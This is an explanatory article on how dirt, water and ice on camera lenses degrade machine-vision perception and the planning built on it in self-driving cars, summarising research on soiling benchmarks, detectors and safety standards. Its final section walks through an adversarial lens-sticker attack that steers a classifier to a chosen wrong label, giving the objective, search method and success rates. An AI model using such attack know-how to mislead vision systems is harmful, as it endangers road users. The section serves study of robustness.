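# Dirty camera lenses and wrong world models: how sensor contamination misleads machine vision and the reasoning built on it

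## How dirt on a lens changes an image and what a machine builds from it

Machine vision software uses camera images to work out which objects are present, where they are and how they move. Cars, delivery robots and robot arms depend on it, and many of their cameras get mud, dust, water, ice and insects on the lens or on the cover in front of it. This contamination, which engineers also call soiling, changes the light that reaches the sensor, so the image no longer matches the scene. The software may then report something false and assign it a probability close to 1. In many machines, the part that chooses the next movement receives the report but not the image.

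### From speck to patch

A car's camera focuses on things several metres away or further, so a speck on its lens is far too close to be in focus. The light that reaches one pixel enters through the whole opening of the lens and narrows, as a cone, to a point on the sensor. NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) describes software that uses this cone to calculate how dust changes each pixel, and draws artificial dust marks for testing vision programs. A speck that fills a tenth of the cone's cross-section removes a tenth of the pixel's light, and the rest arrives as usual. The cones of neighbouring pixels overlap at the front of the lens, so the same speck sits in many of them and appears in the image as a wide, faint spot. The spot has the shape of the lens opening (usually a circle), whatever the shape of the speck. Making the opening smaller narrows the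 cones, so the speck fills more of each one and the spot gets smaller and darker.

NASA's model covers only dark spots. Dirt also scatters light from the surroundings into the lens, which brightens that part of the image. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, separated the two effects by projecting a shifting checkerboard onto a scene and photographing it through a dirty lens. The black squares gave off no light, so any brightness in them had to come from the dirt. This added haze depended on the total light falling on the lens, not on what was behind the dirt. The same smear can therefore be faint under cloud and bright when the sun hits the lens. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (Li and Cao, 2025) describes the effect of muddy water and dirt on windows the same way.

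For a small dot, dimming and added light fit into one line of arithmetic. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, treat the patch as a blend of the original image and the colour of the dot:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × dirt colour

Here α is the weight of the dirt at that pixel, between 0 and 1. It is highest in the middle of the patch and fades to nothing outside it. Take a scale on which 0 is black and 1 is white, a bright pixel of 0.8, dark dirt of 0.1 and an α of 0.3. The new value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. A darker neighbour that started at 0.2 comes out at 0.17, so the gap between the two pixels shrinks from 0.6 to 0.42, or 70% of what it was. The outline of a pedestrian behind such a patch is still in the image, only weaker. Gu and colleagues make the same point about fine detail in general: it partly survives wherever some light gets through.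 (Their α is the share of light that passes, the reverse of the α used here.)

The formula suits small marks and decent light. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) separates opaque soiling (such as mud, dust and snow) from translucent soiling (water), and notes that mud can block a camera completely. In that case α = 1, so the old pixel drops out of the formula and no software can recover it from that image. A water drop bends light as well as dimming it, so parts of the scene appear in the wrong place, which simple blending does not account for.

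### From patch to probability

An image classifier is a neural network with a fixed list of possible answers, called classes. For each image, it computes one raw score per class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the classes are car, lorry and pedestrian, and the scores are 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If another image produces scores of 7, 5 and 4, each three points higher, the probabilities are the same, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores.

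That level can help indicate whether the image resembles anything in the training data. One way to preserve it is to take the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, which is 4.17 for the first image above and 7.17 for the second. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) calls the negative of this number the "energy" and compares two images given to a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. One image came from the same collection as the training images, and the other came from a collection of house numbers, which fit none of the ten categories. Their softmax scores were almost identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies differed much more clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11.

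A network can also give a high probability to a wrong answer when the image belongs to a class it knows. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, show an image that a network misclassified with a probability of 0.998, although it ranked the true class 27th. An easy image scored 1.0. The image pairs in both papers were selected as illustrations, and none of the images were taken through a dirty lens. They show that a strange or misread image can receive a high probability, but not how often this happens or how often mud causes it.

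A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, giving fuller bins more weight. An error of zero is ideal. Calibration depends on the images as well as the model, so a model can be well calibrated on clean photographs and badly calibrated on muddy ones. The tests on corrupted images examine this difference.

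Confidence is still useful on ordinary images. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier that got 708 of 10,000 clean test images wrong, then added a rule that rejected an image when its predicted probabilities were too evenly spread. The rule accepted about 85% of the images, and only 2% of the accepted answers were wrong. Gogulapati could also give a statistical guarantee on the error rate, but it assumes that future images come from the same population as those used to set the rule, which is no longer true when mud splashes the lens.

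Mud on a lens produces a corruption, which is image damage that isn't targeted at a particular model, such as blur, noise or fog. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Mud causes a shift if the training images were all clean, but much less of one if many were taken through dirty lenses. A shift can also occur without any damage, such as when a clean camera is moved to a country with unfamiliar road signs.

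An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that has been optimised to make a model err. Li and colleagues write the classifier as f and the change as π, and search for a π that makes f(π(x)) differ from f(x) although a person would barely notice the difference between the images. The search raises the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. Such a search can produce a pattern of dots on a lens that may look much like dirt. Errors under these dots indicate how badly a model can do when someone picks the pattern, rather than how it typically does under random mud.

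### From probability to movement

Labeling an object is only the first step in a machine's decision. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic design for self-driving cars. A perception stage turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into objects with classes, positions and speeds. Combining data from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. A prediction stage then forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner picks a path, and a control stage converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

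The world model is the system's internal account of the scene, and it sits between perception and the planner. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a self-driving car's world model as the local road layout plus the positions and relevant attributes of road users and obstructions. The car chooses actions by predicting how this model will change, so an obstacle missing from the model does not affect the planned path. The model also carries information from one camera frame to the next, so a false label can disturb the predictions for some time or fade as later frames correct it.

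Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from the car industry's safety standard: a fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a difference between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. The paper counts outside causes as faults, so mud on the lens is a fault. Labelling a pedestrian as a signpost is an error, and a car not braking is a failure, though many faults never lead to one.

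Engineers build the chain in two main ways. In a modular system, separate programs pass each other compact results, typically a list of objects. In an end-to-end system, a single network learns the whole task, from pixels to a path or to steering and acceleration. Its world model can be a learned internal state instead of a list. *SpaRC-AD* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network encodes sensor data into such a state and decodes it into driving. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's driver-assistance software became a single network with version 12 in 2024. The two designs overlap, however. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts Tesla in a mixed category of networks whose recognisable modules are trained together, and reports that classic modular systems still dominate on the road.

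The modular design has an obvious attraction. Engineers can read the object list, find the bad entry and repair the program that produced it. The price is that each handover can strip out information about doubt:

| Handover | What moves forward | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Lens to image | A value for each pixel | How much of the value came from dirt |
| Raw scores to probabilities | A probability for each class | The overall level of the scores |
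| Perception to world model | One class, position and speed per object | Runner-up classes, weak detections, and which areas the dirt hid |
| World model to planner | A likely path for each object | Less likely paths, if the forecast keeps only one |

When a lens is dirty, the hidden areas matter most. The planner receives the same object list, with nothing in the left lane, whether the lane is empty or mud covers that part of the image.

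Designers can preserve more of this uncertainty. *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020) relays an argument by McAllister and colleagues that every module should accept uncertainty from the one before and pass its own to the next, because otherwise perception errors spread through the pipeline. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues say in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) that most systems don't do this. They tried to measure the difference by comparing two closely related programs that predict how road users will move. One was built to use the probabilities of all classes for each road user, and the other had no such input. Each fed its predictions to the same planner in a simulator where the car's choices affected what happened next. When the planner planned eight seconds ahead, the version built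 to use probabilities scored 0.79 and the other scored 0.55.

The simulator's data contained no class probabilities, so the better program can't have gained from uncertainty about object classes during the test. Any real advantage came from what it had learned in training. A crude rule, that everything keeps moving at its current velocity, scored 0.72 and easily beat the weaker program. The experiment supports the idea that well-calibrated forecasts help a planner, but it is weak evidence that passing uncertainty along would help in a working car.

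End-to-end networks avoid the narrow object list. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) attributes lost information and accumulating error to compact interfaces, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that the dense internal features of end-to-end designs preserve more of the scene. But a network that outputs one steering angle does not indicate how close it came to outputting another, unless its designers added an output for that. Its internal state is also much harder to inspect than an object list, so an engineer may struggle to find where the mud caused an error.

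### Four responses to a bad image

A stage in the chain, or the chain as a whole, can produce good enough output from wrong input. Sensor fusion often does this. For example, the camera may miss a pedestrian that the radar detects, and the combined estimate is still right. But Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. Nobody then knows to clean the lens, and the car keeps driving correctly with one fewer working sensor than its designers counted on.

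A planner can pass on a perception error at roughly the same size. If perception places a cyclist half a metre too far left, the planner steers around a point half a metre too far left. Safety checks can fail in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a guard, a simple, well-tested program that checks each proposed action before the car carries it out. If the guard uses the same world model as the planner, it will approve a path through an obstacle missing from that model.

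A later processing stage can amplify the error. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, an error covering a few pixels of the image that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Amplification is likely wherever a stage has to choose between distinct options, because a slight change in the scores near the boundary between "stop" and "go" reverses the action.

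A machine can also check whether its own sensors still work well enough, which is called degradation detection, and fall back on something safer if they don't. For a soiled lens, *SoilingNet* (2019) describes washing the camera, reducing the confidence of the vision programs, or switching them off. Switching everything off at the first speck is simplest but wasteful, because much of the image may be clean. A detector that also reports where the dirt is and how bad it is allows a milder response. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on other sensors when deciding to brake if its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle. This works only if the network's confidence falls when its output becomes less reliable.

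Falling back on a simpler system has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking that relies on a simple sensor such as radar and works without the main world model. Such a system can brake unnecessarily, or so hard that the car behind runs into it. In their example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard. They propose a third system between the two, with its own simpler model, that would have treated the object as a possible hazard earlier and changed lanes.

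## Mud, dust and water on car cameras: measured effects and detection

To measure how much dirt on a lens reduces a vision program's performance, researchers need two images of the same scene, one taken through a clean lens and one through a dirty lens. A moving car can't easily record both. Most groups therefore add artificial dirt to clean photographs, and the performance losses they report depend heavily on how they draw the dirt.

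### Painting mud onto clean photographs

Much of the early work came from the car-parts company Valeo, whose fisheye cameras help with parking and driving in slow traffic. These cameras sit low on the car with no windscreen in front of them, so the tyres splash them with mud and water. Valeo's public image collection, WoodScape (2019), includes many views through dirty lenses.

*Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2021) describes how its team collected such images. They put a random pattern of dirt, mostly mud, water or detergent foam, on a lens, sent drivers out for a while, and then repeated the process. Annotators drew polygons around the dirty areas. This was slow, and the outlines were rough because dirt that close to a lens has no sharp edge in the image. The team had no clean image of the same view, so they couldn't measure how much the dirt worsened the vision software's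 performance.

So Uřičář and colleagues generated dirt instead. They trained a neural network called a CycleGAN to turn clean photographs into dirty ones. It can learn without matching pairs, but it repaints the whole image, including the parts that should stay clean. They therefore used a second network, trained on the polygons, to mark the pixels that looked like dirt. The software softened the edges of this mask and used it to blend the clean and dirty versions. The formula is the same as for a dot on a lens, with α taken from the mask at each pixel, so everything outside the dirt stays unchanged. The mask also serves as a label, so nobody has to draw polygons for the generated images. The researchers didn't expect this version to handle water well, and their examples show opaque dirt.

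They made 10,000 pairs of clean and dirty images and trained two copies of a standard segmentation network, one on the clean images and one on the dirty ones. A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road or car. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for a class is the area where the network's labels and the true labels overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, and it is averaged over all classes. They repeated the test on Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary street photographs.

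| Training images | WoodScape, clean test | WoodScape, dirty test | Cityscapes, clean test | Cityscapes, dirty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.6% | 34.8% | 38.1% | 26.6% |
| Dirty | 52.1% | 48.2% | 35.5% | 38.0% |

Dirt lowered the first WoodScape network's score by 21.8 points, more than a third. Training on dirty images recovered most of that loss but lowered the score on clean images by 4.5 points. Part of the gain comes from guesswork, because the labels for the hidden pixels came from the clean originals and the network learned to fill in what probably lay behind the mud. Uřičář and colleagues call this less reliable than working from a clean view. A guess that the road continues behind a patch of mud is usually right, but it is wrong if a person is standing there.

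### Dirt in a bird's-eye view

Newer driving software often merges the images from all its cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the car's surroundings seen from above. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) tests how simulated dirt, fog and raindrops affect such a map. The images came from nuScenes, a public collection of city drives recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. The network marked which parts of the map vehicles occupied. With cameras alone, contamination cut its IoU from 47.4% to 34.3%. Adding radar and lidar data made this drop smaller.

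Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025, *Descriptor*) then released Occluded nuScenes, a copy of the same collection with four kinds of simulated damage to the camera images. They measured the strength of each kind by comparing clean and damaged images using structural similarity, an index of brightness, contrast and local structure that equals 1 for identical images.

| Simulated damage | What the software does | Settings | Mean drop in similarity |
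|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Adds random patches, stronger where the image is bright | Opacity 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.43, 0.73, 0.88 |
| Water | Smears the image in one direction, then blends in droplets | Opacity 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.45 |
| Scratches | Blends in pictures of scratches | Mixed severities | 0.34 |
| WoodScape patterns | Blurs the image inside the outlines of real dirt | Four blur sizes | 0.074 |

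Dirt damaged the images by far the most, but there is less evidence about how it affected perception. Kumar and colleagues list one clean and one damaged score for each of three networks, without splitting them by contaminant or severity. The vehicle-marking network's fall from 47.4% to 34.3% repeats the result of the earlier bird's-eye study, so it isn't independent evidence. A network that maps the road from cameras and radar lost 15% of its score, and one that detects objects with cameras and lidar lost 14%. The extra sensors may not explain these smaller losses, because the three networks did different tasks and used different scores. The bird's-eye study is better evidence that other sensors help, because it added them while keeping the task the same.

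### Which contaminants hurt most

The best source for a comparison by contaminant is an older paper, *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2022). Ceccarelli and Secci listed the ways each part of a camera can fail, from the lens to the image processor. They then wrote software to simulate the failures in 130 settings and applied each setting to about 500 street images from Karlsruhe, Germany. They ran six car detectors on the resulting images. Four detectors used a single camera, and the other two used a pair of cameras with the failure simulated in only one.

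Most of the dirt and scratches did little harm, and most detectors stayed within 5% of their clean score. Lens flare did more harm, cutting the least affected single-camera detector from 87% to 60% and the most affected from 89% to 57%, while the two-camera detectors lost at most 13 points. Every detector fell below 60% at a level of blur where a person could still make out the cars. In the worst cases, ice and condensation severely affected all six detectors, though the loss depended on how much of the picture the ice crystals or droplets covered.

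In *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025) placed single droplets of real water on a glass cover in front of a camera, then sprayed the glass with up to 1 millilitre. They measured sharpness by the finest pattern the camera could show with at least half its original contrast. A 10-microlitre droplet reduced sharpness by as much as 80%. The heaviest spray covered 55% of plain glass but only 44% of glass with a water-repellent coating, where droplets stay rounder and spread less. On plain glass, half as much water was enough to bring sharpness close to zero. They also pointed the wet camera at a large screen showing streets, people and vehicles, and ran several object detectors on the images. Detection scores for small objects fell by up to 90%.

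These results suggest that the area covered matters more than the substance. Specks and scratches leave most of the view intact, but ice, condensation and spray can spoil all of it. Baris, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*, which combined simulated obstructions with video compression. Retraining improved detection by up to 35%, but performance still fell by up to 90% when more than 80% of pixels were affected. The area covered also explains why "dirt" looks nearly harmless in one study and disastrous in another. Ceccarelli and Secci mostly added marks that left enough of the view for detection, while the heaviest dirt in Occluded nuScenes destroyed most of the image structure.

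The ranking can change when a program has to drive. Ceccarelli and Secci put 17 of their failure settings into a simulator, where a driving program with a single front camera had to reach a destination without a collision. It made 150 runs with each setting and 150 with clean images, and had four collisions on the clean images. The five worst failures were condensation, blur, noise, a completely black image and scratches, which most of the detectors had tolerated. The comparison with the detectors is loose because the simulator test used a single scratch pattern and much smaller images. Most collisions happened in turns, and the program could generally still avoid a vehicle straight ahead.

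A picture in *Let's Get Dirty* fits this pattern. A large water drop covers part of a bus and part of the road, and the software still detects the bus but labels the road badly. A bus has a strong outline and a familiar shape, so it can still be recognizable when partly covered. The edge of a road is often a faint line, and a car needs that line most when turning. Later fault-injection work on Baidu's Apollo driving software examined how faults affect a whole vehicle with several sensors.

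### Missed objects and invented ones

The usual scores combine missed objects with false detections, although a miss may cause a car to hit something and a false detection may only make it brake unnecessarily. Suppose vehicles occupy 100 cells of a bird's-eye map. A network that finds 50 of those cells and adds none has an intersection over union (IoU) of 50/100. A network that finds all 100 but also marks 100 empty cells as vehicles has an IoU of 100/200, so both networks score 50%.

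Ceccarelli and Secci use average precision, which has the same problem because it combines precision (the share of reported cars that are real) with recall (the share of real cars reported). They also require the detector's box to overlap the true one by at least 70%, so if dirt makes the detector draw a box badly around a real car, the result counts as both a missed car and an invented one. In segmentation the two errors nearly always occur together, because a network that has to label every pixel will assign some class to the mud.

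The evidence is clearest for missed objects. In the bird's-eye study, vehicles were missing from the map where contamination covered the camera's view, as one would expect if dirt weakens outlines. Neither Ceccarelli and Secci nor Kumar and colleagues count detections of nonexistent objects separately, so their results can't show how often dirt causes them. Flare spots and distorted reflections in droplets could plausibly cause such detections, but a drop in average precision doesn't prove that they did.

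### How close simulated dirt comes to real dirt

Uřičář and colleagues asked people to tell real dirty images from generated ones. Non-experts couldn't, but experts sometimes noticed blurry texture or an unfamiliar pattern.

A stricter test is whether training on generated dirt teaches a network to detect real dirt. The team trained networks to mark dirty pixels and tested them on 2,000 real images. A network trained on 8,000 real images scored 73.95%, while one trained on 8,000 generated images scored 47.41%. Training on both sets raised the score to 91.71%. The larger number of images doesn't fully explain that gain, because doubling the real set with flipped and contrast-adjusted copies gave only 78.20%. Generated images evidently add useful variety to real ones but are a poor substitute for them.

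The simulations in Occluded nuScenes are simpler, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the results only approximate real damage. The WoodScape patterns have the outlines of real dirt, but the software only blurs the photograph inside them. A patch of solid mud therefore becomes light haze, which helps explain why this damage barely changed the similarity index. None of the four formulas includes the total light falling on the lens, so the simulated dirt can't brighten as real dirt does when the car turns towards a low sun.

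Kim and colleagues avoid these problems by using real droplets, and they criticise earlier studies for simulating them. But their detection test was also partly artificial, because every object was on a flat screen one metre from the camera and two halogen lamps simulated headlights and streetlights. Distances and brightness vary much more on a real road. The percentages in all these studies are best read as results for particular patterns, not as predictions of what a given splash of mud will do.

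### How software finds dirt on a lens

A soiling detector locates dirt on the lens so that the rest of the system can treat the affected parts of the image as unreliable. Its training starts with images in which polygons mark the soiled areas, each with a class such as transparent or opaque. Software divides each image into a grid of tiles and calculates how much of each tile each class covers. The network then learns to predict these tile labels from the image alone. Given a new camera frame, it returns a coarse map of clean and dirty tiles.

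Tile size limits what the map can show. *SoilingNet* used tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, which could each be partly dirty and partly clean. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) uses tiles of 4 by 4 pixels and records the share of each class. If a tile has 9 opaque pixels, 4 semi-transparent ones and 3 clean ones, its coverage values are 56%, 25% and 19%, and it is labelled opaque because that share is the largest. Passing the coverage values to later stages along with the label would show that about a fifth of the tile is still usable.

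The most detailed option is a mask that labels every pixel. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained nine segmentation networks to produce such masks on WoodScape. The best reached 94.0% accuracy, against a published 87.4% for *TiledSoilingNet*. They warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Valeo used its full set of 76,448 images but released only 5,000.

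They also found a flaw in the public WoodScape data. Its frames come in runs of seven or eight from the same scene and camera, and the official split scattered these runs across the training and test sets. A network could therefore do well on the test by recognising a scene and a splash of mud it had already seen. Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together. *TiledSoilingNet* took only two frames per second of video to avoid near-copies, but dried mud doesn't move in half a second, so near-copies can still end up in both sets unless each recording is kept whole in one of them.

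A detector can also rely too much on the camera positions in its training images. Bauer (2023), in *A Feature-based Approach for the Recognition of Image Quality Degradation*, built a much simpler program that reduces each image to 20 statistics about brightness, blur, contrast and edges, and classifies the whole image as clean or soiled. When trained on images from all four cameras on a car, it classified 98.7% correctly, compared with 99.9% for a neural network. When both were trained on only the front and rear cameras and tested on all four, the simple program got 91.8% right and the network 84.0%. A carmaker that moves a camera to a new position would need to test its detector again.

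Uřičář and colleagues point out that mud usually stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it. Comparing frames can therefore also help a program detect mud, although it helps less when the car is parked or water is running down the lens.

### Why thin films are hard to detect

Opaque mud is easier to detect than a thin film of dust or water because mud hides the scene, while a thin film only makes it slightly paler or softer. If α is 0.1, the contrast between two neighbouring pixels falls by 10%, which fog or poor focus could also cause. The haze from dirt brightens with the light on the lens, so a film may be hard to detect until sunlight makes the haze bright enough to render the camera useless.

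People have trouble classifying films too, and the networks learn from their labels. WoodScape separates "transparent" from "semi-transparent" dirt by whether objects can be recognised through the blur, and annotators judge this differently. Beránek and colleagues checked the images by hand and found plainly wrong outlines in 685, unclear boundaries between classes in another 519, and inconsistent use of the two classes in about 1,375. If no image was counted twice, that is roughly half of the public collection. They proposed a clearer rule, under which a region is transparent if lines keep their shape and semi-transparent if lines are distorted. But their test set kept its original labels, so even the 94.0% measures agreement with labels that are partly wrong.

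Thin films are also rare in the training data. Only about a tenth of the training frames in *SoilingNet* contained transparent dirt without opaque dirt, and a network has little chance to learn to detect films if most of its dirty images also contain obvious mud. This weakness matters outside the laboratory, and a US safety investigation is examining how Tesla's driver assistance detects poor visibility in glare, fog and dust.

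### What happens after a detection

The most direct response is to clean the lens, which some systems do by spraying it with water and others by shaking off the dirt with ultrasound. Washing can briefly make things worse, since detergent foam is one of the contaminants that Uřičář and colleagues list. Coatings can make cleaning easier, but they wear out. In *Fouling and Cleaning of Transparent, Functional Coatings for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2022), Peczonczyk, Misovski and colleagues built a test stand that repeatedly soils and cleans lens covers, and aged three coatings to study how wear affects cleaning.

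Bajpayee, in *DRIVE Labs*, describes ClearSightNet, an NVIDIA network that marks fully blocked areas of the camera image in red and areas of reduced visibility in green. It also calculates the percentage of the image affected, and takes about a millisecond per frame. If the dirt stays, the car can use these results to lower its confidence in the camera data, prompt the driver to clean the lens or windscreen, or prevent automated driving from starting.

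Bajpayee does not specify how high the percentage should be before the car refuses. A single threshold would be crude, because location matters as much as area. A small patch over the lane ahead can be more dangerous than a large one over the sky.

### Lens dirt among other sensor faults

Possenti and colleagues sort faults in cameras, lidar and radar into five categories by root cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Mud, dirt and insects on a sensor's window are environmental faults, as are rain, condensation and glare. A cracked lens is a hardware fault. If moisture enters through the crack and condenses, the fault counts as a combination, because the crack and the condensation together scatter light in more complex ways.

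The categories determine which safety standard applies. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic parts that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from parts whose performance isn't good enough for the conditions. A muddy camera normally falls under ISO 21448 because its electronics are working as designed. A self-test that checks only for broken electronics could therefore pass a camera whose view is almost completely blocked. The taxonomy has a separate entry for dust on the image sensor inside the camera, where no washer can reach it.

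Possenti and colleagues provide software with 94 routines for imitating these faults, 41 of them for cameras. It can insert a fault into a stretch of consecutive frames and label each frame with the fault's type and severity, so engineers can measure how quickly a detector detects a splash and how soon it recovers after cleaning. The paper shows examples of the damaged data but doesn't measure how the damage affects perception software.

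Its entry for dirty windows applies to cameras, lidar and radar. Mud blocks a lidar's laser light, and deposits on a radar's cover weaken its signal. The studies in which radar and lidar made up for a dirty camera don't show what happens when one splash from a passing lorry hits all three.

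## Dots on a lens designed to cause a chosen mistake

Dirt normally lands on a lens by chance, but someone who can reach the camera could choose where each speck goes. Li and colleagues showed in 2019 that a few well-placed dots can make a classifier give an object a particular wrong label. They put a transparent sticker with six small dots over a camera lens and pointed the camera at a computer keyboard. The classifier labeled the keyboard a computer mouse in more than half of the video frames. The dots appeared in the picture as faint, blurry spots that most people would take for dust.

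### One pattern for every view

Most earlier physical attacks changed the object, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign. A sticker on the lens affects everything the camera sees but stays the same from frame to frame, so its pattern has to work on images of the object from many angles and distances. This makes the pattern a universal perturbation. The attack is also targeted, because the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance.

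Li and colleagues write the problem this way:

choose π to maximise the average, over images x of class y\*, of ℓ(f(π(x)), y\*) − ℓ(f(π(x)), y′)

As before, f is the classifier and π is the change made by the dots. The loss is ℓ, the true class is y\* (keyboard), and the target class is y′ (mouse). The first term grows as the classifier gets worse at recognising keyboards, and the second shrinks as its answers move towards "mouse".

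The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a label. With that loss, the expression becomes the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the true class's probability. If the true class, "keyboard", has a probability of 0.85 and the target, "mouse", has 0.01, the result is −4.4. If the dots change these to 0.2 and 0.6, the result rises to 1.1. Under softmax, this number is also the raw score for "mouse" minus the raw score for "keyboard". The attacker looks for the dots that raise this gap the most, averaged over many photographs.

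The optics severely limit the search. An out-of-focus dot can only add a soft patch of colour. When Li and colleagues tried smaller dots, the patch shrank to a certain size and then only became fainter. This rules out the fine, grainy patterns of most digital attacks, in which neighbouring pixels can change in opposite directions. A digital attack on a 224-by-224-pixel colour image can adjust 150,528 numbers. The researchers set the size, opacity and softness of their dots from measurements of real ones, so they only had to choose a position and one of ten colours for each dot.

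Their program placed one dot at a time, testing 2,025 positions in every colour and keeping the best combination. It went through the dots repeatedly until the score stopped improving, then adjusted their positions slightly.

### How often the chosen label appeared

The attack was aimed at ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In the first tests, software added six dots to ImageNet test photographs. Accuracy on keyboards fell from 85% to 48%, and 36% of the keyboards were classified as computer mice. Across 50 randomly chosen classes, each paired with a random target label, accuracy fell from 74% to 42%, and the classifier gave the target label 31% of the time. Without the dots, it gave the target labels about 0% of the time.

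Using more dots raised the success rate. For the keyboard and mouse, it rose from 27.9% with one dot to 49.6% with ten. The 49.6% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but it comes from this digital test, not a real camera.

For the physical test, Li and colleagues recorded five videos of 1,000 frames each through six-dot stickers:

| Object and chosen wrong label | Chosen label | Correct label | Another wrong label |
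|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as mouse | 548 | 271 | 181 |
| Keyboard as space bar | 522 | 320 | 158 |
| Street sign as guitar pick | 605 | 194 | 201 |
| Street sign as envelope | 525 | 222 | 253 |
| Coffee mug as candle | 427 | 330 | 243 |
| All five videos | 2,627 (52.5%) | 1,337 (26.7%) | 1,036 (20.7%) |

The chosen label was the most common one in all five videos, so a tracking program that kept the most frequent label across frames would have stored the wrong object every time. Averaging over frames helps against noise that changes from frame to frame, but these dots pushed every frame towards the same mistake.

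Frames from one video resemble each other, so the sample is closer to five trials than to 5,000. Unusual angles alone cause some errors, and there are no matching videos through a clean lens to show how many, but angles alone would rarely produce the chosen label so often. Pairing "keyboard" with "space bar" also makes the attack easier, since a keyboard has a space bar.

The attackers also had full access to the classifier, including its internal calculations, and designed the stickers for that one model. The results only count labels, so they don't show how confident the classifier was in its wrong answers. Keeping the dots faint and physically possible made the attack much weaker. When Li and colleagues dropped those limits, the classifier labeled 83% of street signs in the digital test "projector", but the pattern was bright and far too opaque to miss.

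### Why small changes add up

A simple classifier can show why a directed change is so much stronger than a random one. Suppose it sorts 10,000-pixel images into two classes by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. The sum is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right class's probability to the wrong class's. If the log-odds are 2, the right class has a probability of 88%.

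An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then lowers the log-odds by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but 10,000 pixels together lower them by 5, from 2 to −3. The wrong class now has a probability of 95%.

If the same changes have random directions, they mostly cancel. Their total is typically about √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05, which moves the probability by about half a percentage point. Matching the directions to the weights therefore makes the total 100 times as large. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image size.

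A linear formula often approximates how a real network responds to a small change in its input, even though the network is not linear. One of the first attack methods, which Li and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and others, uses such an approximation to find the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

A smear of ordinary dirt darkens or brightens a whole patch together, so the pixel changes aren't independent, but they don't follow the weights either. Suppose mud darkens a quarter of the image, or 2,500 pixels, by 0.2. If positive and negative weights are randomly mixed within the patch, the log-odds typically move by √2,500 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.1. If all the weights in the patch have the same sign, they move by 5, as much as in the deliberate attack.

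The effect of uniform darkening depends on what the classifier responds to in the darkened part of the image. If it relies on fine texture, the effects largely cancel, but if it relies on a broad bright area, they add up. The direction of the shift is also a matter of chance, so it can even favour the right answer. However, dirt also weakens the contrast behind it, which removes evidence for the right answer more often than it adds any.

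Like mud, the dots on the sticker are too blurry to match the weights pixel by pixel, so the search has to find places where a broad spot happens to push the scores toward the chosen mistake. This is why the sticker is weaker than a digital attack. It also means a natural splash could land in a harmful place, though it is unlikely to hit several such places at once in the right colours.

### Chosen marks compared with random ones

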